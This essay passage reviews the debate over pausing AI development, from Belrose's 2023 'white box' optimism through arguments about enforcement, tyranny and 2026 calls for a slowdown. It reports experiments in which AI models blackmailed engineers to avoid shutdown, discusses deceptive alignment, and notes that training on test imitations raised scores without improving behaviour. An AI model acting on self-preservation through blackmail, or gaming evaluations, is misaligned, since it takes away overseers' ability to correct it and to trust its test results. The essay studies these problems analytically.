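Belrose's more original reason for optimism came from comparing neural networks with brains. Parents and teachers cannot see which of a child's neurons are firing or adjust the connections between them. They rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably decent. A neural network's developers can read and change all its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Belrose called such a system a white box and thought developers should be able to align it more reliably than parents can align a child.

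The main tool for doing so is gradient descent, the standard method of training. Developers run the network on some examples and measure the error in its output. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the weight's slope, and the slopes of all the weights together make up the gradient. The developers then move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

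new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The developers repeat this until performance stops improving.

Belrose thought that a model could hardly ever trick this procedure, because all of its "thoughts" are part of the calculation that training adjusts. A secret plan to kill people, for example, would take up part of the network without helping the model earn good ratings. Gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, so it would almost surely weaken the plan. Belrose saw a precedent in the brain's reward system, which adjusts neural connections directly by simple rules and reliably gives people empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Edoardo Pona thought this comparison was too kind to humans, most of whom may be harmless only because they lack power. Pona would trust very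 few people with a thousand times ordinary human abilities.

The argument about the secret plan has a gap, because a weight's slope depends only on how that weight affects the error during training. If the plan affects none of the model's answers in training, the slopes of the weights behind it are zero, and only the preference for simplicity can remove it. But if the model answers well because good ratings serve some other aim, the planning improves its score, and gradient descent will preserve or strengthen it. This is the deceptive alignment that some supporters of a total stop fear.

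Much therefore depends on what kind of simplicity training favours. Evan Hubinger, who had written about how likely deceptive alignment is, was hopeful because he believed that neural networks do *not* have a true bias towards simplicity. Belrose replied that "simple" here meant something different from Hubinger's theoretical idea, but was still researching exactly what it meant. "Almost surely" therefore rests on an unfinished theory.

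Byrnes objected to the term "white box", comparing a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Researchers spend months working out what small parts of a model do, and Byrnes argued that easy access to the parameters helps only if they know what to look for. Belrose answered that running gradient descent on a network costs almost nothing, and that this was enough for "good-enough alignment". Belrose, who works on interpretability, called it "icing on the cake".

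Byrnes still objected that being easy to change is different from being easy to understand. A black box can have many knobs, and a thermostat with a broken dial is easy to understand even though it can't be adjusted. Byrnes seems right about the term. The remaining claim is that developers can easily change how a model behaves on the examples they use in training, and that the change will last in situations they did not test.

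Harth doubted the second half of that claim. Harth thought RLHF might only teach a model to play a nicer character, without giving it the aims its developers intend. Belrose replied that to "internalise" a goal means to keep pursuing it in new situations. This made the dispute about generalisation, which researchers can test, and Belrose expected language models to generalise "pretty well to unseen domains". Harth asked what would happen if future systems were dangerous in ways that current ones never show. McGrath suggested looking for early signs, since clumsy deception that researchers can catch may well appear before skilful deception that they cannot. Joe Collman pointed out that catching some kinds of deception does not rule out the rest. Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, judged the question unresolved.

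### What later models showed

Developers have since put far more capable models into new situations, and the first results went against Belrose. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials, according to an extract from Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*.

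Anthropic's explanation bears on the white box argument. The blackmail came from the model's initial training on text, not from faulty rewards later, according to the newsletter item *How Anthropic aligns its models*. RLHF had not removed it because the RLHF data consisted of ordinary chat and did not cover models using tools autonomously. Gradient descent could adjust every weight, but the data contained no examples in which blackmail lowered the score. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) adds that Anthropic mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In 2023 Belrose had counted training on human text as a reason for optimism because such text is full of human values, but it is also full of stories about computers that kill people.

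This shows that models that behave well in conversation may not do so when they act independently, but it doesn't show that these models had the lasting secret plans that Harth and others feared.

The findings about the remedy were more favourable to Belrose's argument. Kutasov and colleagues found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. In one experiment, described in *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a model used blackmail in 22 per cent of cases designed to tempt it. Training it on examples of good responses reduced this to 15 per cent, and adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3 per cent.

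The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The test put the model itself in the dilemma, so the training had to carry over to a different role. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. Training on the imitations improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this evaluation, though a perfect score on a known test cannot show how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought of.

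Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic about alignment training as a whole, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly". Kutasov's team showed that well-chosen training can carry over widely, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim about what often happens. Belrose was right that researchers could study generalisation by experiment, but too confident about what they would find.

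The blackmail research also helps test the claim that alignment research needs stronger models. Anthropic found the problem in Claude 4, its most capable family at the time, and a halt at GPT-4's level might well have delayed the discovery. A limit of 10^26 FLOP might not have, since several of the earlier Opus models were probably trained with less. Finding the remedy did not require the newest models. Kutasov and colleagues worked on older Claude models, and Anthropic has run similar experiments on open models as small as Llama 3.1 8B, far smaller than the leading models of 2023. Colbourn and Leong were therefore right that useful experiments remained to be done at or below GPT-4's level, though researchers may not have known to run this one until a stronger model misbehaved.

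Some other findings do depend on stronger models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that some oversight problems grow with capability. A halt at GPT-4's level would have kept researchers from learning this, but developers also wouldn't have built the models that are harder to oversee. The need for stronger models is therefore a better argument for pausing later, as the surgical and conditional proposals would, than for never pausing.

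## Would development move elsewhere, or the pause never end?

A pause that starts later still has to cover enough of the world to work, and Belrose thought no pause could do that safely. If only some countries paused, Belrose argued, development would move to places they couldn't regulate. If every country paused, enforcing the agreement would take an institution powerful enough to become a tyranny.

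### If only some countries pause

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists ten effects to expect if campaigners persuaded one or more Western countries to pause. Four concern development that the pause would fail to stop. Illegal laboratories would operate inside the pausing countries, using hardware abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign employers, perhaps working remotely. Governments elsewhere would encourage AI investment to get ahead during the pause. The pause would also become harder to enforce each year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

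Belrose predicted three more effects of a pause. Safety researchers would need government approval in case their results also improved capabilities, which she expected to slow them as much as the FDA slows medicine. Companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by training models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. When to lift the pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

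The other three are conflicts. Pausing countries would be tempted to go to war with countries outside the pause before those countries' research advanced too far. Belrose quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had written that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The pausing countries would also quarrel among themselves, perhaps violently, about when to end the pause. As countries outside it caught up, pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow, increasing the risk of a sudden jump in capability.

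An illegal laboratory seems the least worrying of these. A hidden group could rent enough chips for a training run well below GPT-4's scale, but it would struggle to train a frontier model without a foreign government's help. A rival government is a more serious problem, even for people who don't distrust China. In an email printed in *Pause For Thought*, Zach Stein-Perlman worried less about Chinese values or carelessness than about having more leading laboratories. Stein-Perlman's reason was that a few friendly laboratories can more easily agree not to race near the end. Stein-Perlman also feared that the United States would see China catching up and end its pause early, much as Belrose predicted.

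But Belrose assumed that AI in the other countries would keep improving at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace", so even on Belrose's account, a partial pause would slow AI progress worldwide. Whether that slowdown is worth losing some of the lead depends on how much more careful the leaders are than those behind them.

### Whether rival countries could agree

Belrose thought it very unlikely that every important country would join a pause. Each government could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing development in secret. Belrose didn't consider the ban on chemical weapons a precedent, because autonomous weapons would be far more useful than gas and probably more useful than nuclear bombs. Belrose expected the major powers to rush to develop AI, as they had rushed to build the nuclear bomb in the 1940s.

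Gerald Monroe, a commenter, pressed the nuclear comparison hardest, arguing that the powers with the largest arsenals had made it expensive for poorer countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but nobody had stopped those powers. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one could name a very powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim suggested human cloning and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals once used in many industries, though he admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

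Neither is a close match. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, at a higher price, and cloned humans would give no country an advantage over its neighbours. A country that stops training frontier models has no substitute for them. Manheim's better point was that he wanted to stop only systems nobody had shown to be safe, which is less demanding than banning the whole technology. He added that AI is useful to a government only if the government can control it. A government that believed this would want to stop for its own sake, though Monroe saw no evidence in 2023 that would persuade one.

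Monroe proposed registering and auditing large clusters of AI chips while letting laboratories continue at full speed. A model as capable as a person would need so much hardware, Monroe argued, that authorities could detect it by its power consumption or heat. If that is right, inspectors could use the same signs to check whether a country was keeping to a pause. Monroe's case against a treaty therefore rests on the motives of governments rather than on any difficulty in monitoring compliance.

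Manheim also argued that treaties can do good even when they fail to achieve their stated aim. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every new nuclear state, but fewer countries have the bomb than would have without it. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, did not prevent the Second World War, but he thought it had changed international politics for the better. He could hardly think of a treaty that had backfired. This doesn't quite answer Belrose, who feared a partial pause more than a failed negotiation. But it suggests that a failed attempt at a global treaty need not leave the world worse off, provided that the countries willing to pause don't pause without the rest.

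Six days after Belrose's essay, Manheim posted "How could a moratorium fail?", explaining how his views had changed. Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. He did not accept that it would take a series of extremely improbable events, because he thought countries would want to preserve the status quo. Matthew Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than he had expected. Barnett had also persuaded him that governments might adopt a naive pause of fixed length, which both men thought would be bad. But Manheim still did not believe that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once everyone agreed it was no longer relevant.

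### How a pause could become indefinite

In his own entry in the debate, Barnett considered what would happen if a pause worked. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work and cost less than $25 an hour to run.

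He saw three ways this could happen. Governments might ban the technology, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a pause they had meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or regulators might set rules so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but its nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

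Some moratoriums end quickly, such as Barnett's example of the one scientists observed on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Barnett sorted past cases by whether they had ended, while Herzog and Parson, who studied twelve moratoriums for lessons about climate engineering, sorted them by purpose: some manage a risk, some arise from a conflict of principle and some are part of a bargain. Purpose seems the better guide to how long an AI pause would last, because evidence of safety can end a moratorium meant to manage a risk but will not satisfy people who object to the technology in principle. Barnett expected such people to take over the campaign, along with workers afraid of losing their jobs.

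Barnett also thought that if companies had to prove their models were not hiding their intentions, they might fail for decades or even centuries. One reader replied that a pause of decades would be worthwhile even for a 20 per cent chance of becoming 80 per cent sure that AI was safe. This answers Barnett only if being 80 per cent sure is enough to end the pause, and a government that had spent decades warning its citizens about AI might demand more.

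### Tax havens, cheap training and surveillance

Barnett compared enforcing a long pause to preventing tax havens. Governments would all like to keep taxes on capital high, but any country can attract money from the others by lowering its own, and repeated attempts at an agreement have not stopped this. The rewards of defecting from an AI pause would be much larger. Barnett thought a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

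The number of possible defectors would also grow as training became cheaper. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, Barnett reckoned that training human-level AI should eventually be possible with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, the same run would cost about $62,500 after ten years and less than $4,000 after twenty. An international ban that made chips ten times as expensive would delay these price drops by only about a decade. Better algorithms would cut the cost further, and researchers find many of them in small experiments and share them in papers. Stopping that work would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

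Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called the conclusion uncertain. He quoted Nick Bostrom's description of what this might look like, in which every citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send continuous recordings to a computer, and officials watch whenever the computer detects something suspicious. The harm might also outlast the pause, as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

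The figure of 10^24 FLOP assumes that someone will find a way to train a machine about as efficiently as a brain learns. The leading developers have so far moved in the other direction, and *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and the concentration of power, observes that AI systems are getting bigger and running in ever larger data centres. Both trends can hold at once, because the first developer to reach a given level needs a huge data centre and later developers can use smaller ones. Inspecting large data centres might therefore be enough for the first years of a pause. Inspectors would then have to check smaller and smaller ones, just as a regulator would have to keep lowering the compute ceiling. Barnett's police state would come only at the end of this process, and a pause of five or ten years might finish long before then.

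Barnett also objected that the benefits of a very long pause would shrink with time, since the tenth year of extra safety research is worth less than the first. Meanwhile its harms would grow, as people waited longer for cures for disease and for an economy that might make them many times richer. Bostrom had argued that even a small reduction in existential risk justifies a long delay, because a future civilisation spread across the galaxies would be so valuable. Barnett replied that this holds only if value rises in proportion to resources, people alive today can be replaced without moral loss, future value counts as much as present value, and a delay leaves the eventual civilisation just as good. He thought the last assumption especially weak, because if human values are fragile enough for AI to destroy them, a long period of cultural change could destroy them too.

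Barnett was open to stopping in some circumstances, and agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. But in 2023 he found the evidence for such a catastrophe too abstract. He preferred requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and to get licences before deploying powerful systems. Manheim answered that nobody knew how much time safety research would need, so it was foolhardy not to build a stop button while there was still time. Barnett did not object to rules against dangerous systems, so by the end they disagreed mainly about whether a pause would become permanent.

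### How likely was a tyranny?

Quintin Pope thought AI would concentrate power even without a pause, because large organisations can best afford to train it, and governments and rich people will be able to use it to turn money directly into loyal intelligence. But he did not oppose all regulation. He thought a pause that bound every leading laboratory equally would probably spread power more widely by letting others catch up, while one that bound only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. He worried most about an agency with wide discretion to approve each use of AI. Politicians would fight to control it, and it would have a strong incentive never to recognise that anyone had solved alignment. Pope wanted such an agency to decide only on narrow safety grounds, using the most objective measures available.

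In the comments, Belrose estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if the efforts to enforce a global pause worked. Belrose put the risk from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 per cent, and on these estimates almost no global pause could be worthwhile.

Manheim objected that Belrose's estimate depended on what "worked" meant. Manheim argued that a new world body with its own army, monitoring and stopping chip production, would be far more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspections on all sides. Belrose gave the ordinary treaty some chance of working but thought enforcement would very likely need global government. Manheim replied that arms control had held back nuclear weapons without creating a global government. This is the best evidence either offered, and it favours Manheim, although nuclear inspectors have never had to deal with a weapon that becomes cheaper to build every year.

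Stein-Perlman thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely with or without a pause. He argued that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting totalitarianism, and that most of the good a campaign could do would come from milder restrictions. Barnett found this confidence baffling. He replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had been enormously influential in the twentieth century. But none of those states arose because its citizens wanted to keep a treaty going. Barnett's evidence shows that tyranny is common, but not that a pause would add much to the risk, which is what Stein-Perlman denied.

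### Alexander's verdict and the ban on housing

Scott Alexander sided with Stein-Perlman in the debate's closing essay, calling it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, citing the Kyoto agreement on climate change. He thought plenty of ordinary people would support a ban on AI, but not one that interfered with their laptops. He also expected any pause to be temporary. A forecasting model that predicted transformative AI around 2040 gave a date no later than 2070 even when he severely restricted the computing power it assumed.

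He also wanted AI to arrive eventually. He put the chance that it would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without AI there was a more than 50 per cent chance the world would be dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of synthetic biology. A short, well-aimed pause could reduce the danger from AI without adding much to the danger of going without it.

Many participants argued that China would never agree to a pause. Alexander replied that it was still worth asking. He said the United States could start negotiating and sign only if enough other countries did, so the talks would commit nobody unless they created political pressure to sign a bad treaty. He was willing to try either a regulatory or a surgical pause. It would be strong if other countries joined, and otherwise mild enough that the United States would not fall behind.

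Alexander still had one doubt, because people a century ago would have thought it impossible to ban building houses without a highly competent police state, yet California had effectively done it. Barnett replied by email that the US Supreme Court had upheld zoning laws in 1926 and that people at the time did worry about where they would lead. He also thought housing was a poor comparison, because California can restrict building while Texas allows it, but a ban on AI fails if someone can train a model in Switzerland. He found it inconsistent of Alexander to predict rising totalitarianism in a world without AI while dismissing a clumsy global ban as too far-fetched.

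Alexander conceded part of this. He was surprised by how easily governments can stop things just by making them annoying, and thought they could possibly slow chips and algorithms so much that AI never became cheap enough to escape control. He thought this likelier than a global police state. If he is right, a pause would become permanent through overcautious regulation, the third of Barnett's routes, and the regulatory pause Alexander was willing to try carries the most risk of that.

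### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The argument about China had changed little by 2026, when Alexander published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue. A supporter keeps proposing a pause that the United States and China would both observe and verify, but an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. Alexander wrote that almost nobody wanted a unilateral pause. He quoted Yudkowsky, the campaign group PauseAI and David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, all of whom wanted an international agreement.

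Holly Elmore is at least one exception. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she has said that a pause by one country would still make the world safer than no pause, because it would slow development everywhere. Belrose's own assumption of a "somewhat reduced pace" gives that view some support.

The dialogue also proposes, in some detail, that the United States and China agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a pause and "green lines" that would let them wind it down. Each would monitor the other's data centres, which Alexander expected to be less intrusive than nuclear inspection, and companies could keep running their existing models. He thought China had more reason than the United States to accept because it was behind.

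Some of his readers drew the opposite conclusion from that last point, arguing that China might accept because a pause in training would give it time to catch up in chip manufacturing. Others thought both governments would cheat, or doubted that the US military would ever admit Chinese inspectors. Alexander's opponent raises none of these points, and doesn't make Belrose's argument either. Belrose knew that campaigners wanted an international treaty but expected them to get something less.

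US politics may make that outcome less likely than Belrose supposed. In the exchange around *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, one participant expected national security officials to oppose a unilateral pause so strongly that a president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. The reply was that any pause would still lead determined people to look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape notice. Those routes would be harder to inspect than a data centre, and a treaty would not remove the motive for finding them.

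On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Within two days, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

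Amodei was asking for slower progress rather than a halt. *Deconfusing Pauses*, an earlier forum post, argues that a country can slow AI through ordinary regulation without waiting for the rest of the world, but that a long moratorium needs unprecedented international cooperation. In November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. Such a law could still send some work abroad, but it would send less than a ban, because companies could keep improving their models where they were.

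*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei set a stricter condition for an actual pause. In December he said he would support one only if it was global, verifiable and included China, and he warned against delays by the United States alone. That condition suits a company that would lose ground in a unilateral pause, but Belrose, who did not run such a company, had also feared a unilateral pause in 2023.

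A pause on these terms would avoid most of the leakage that Belrose predicted because it would not begin until the main rival had agreed to it, but that also means it may never begin. It would still be vulnerable to secret violations, and the longer it lasted, the cheaper training would become and the more widely inspectors would have to search. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, and that AI systems that do alignment research could help a great deal. If they do, a pause might end before enforcement became oppressive. But the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as proof that the research had succeeded, which China's initial agreement to the pause would not settle.
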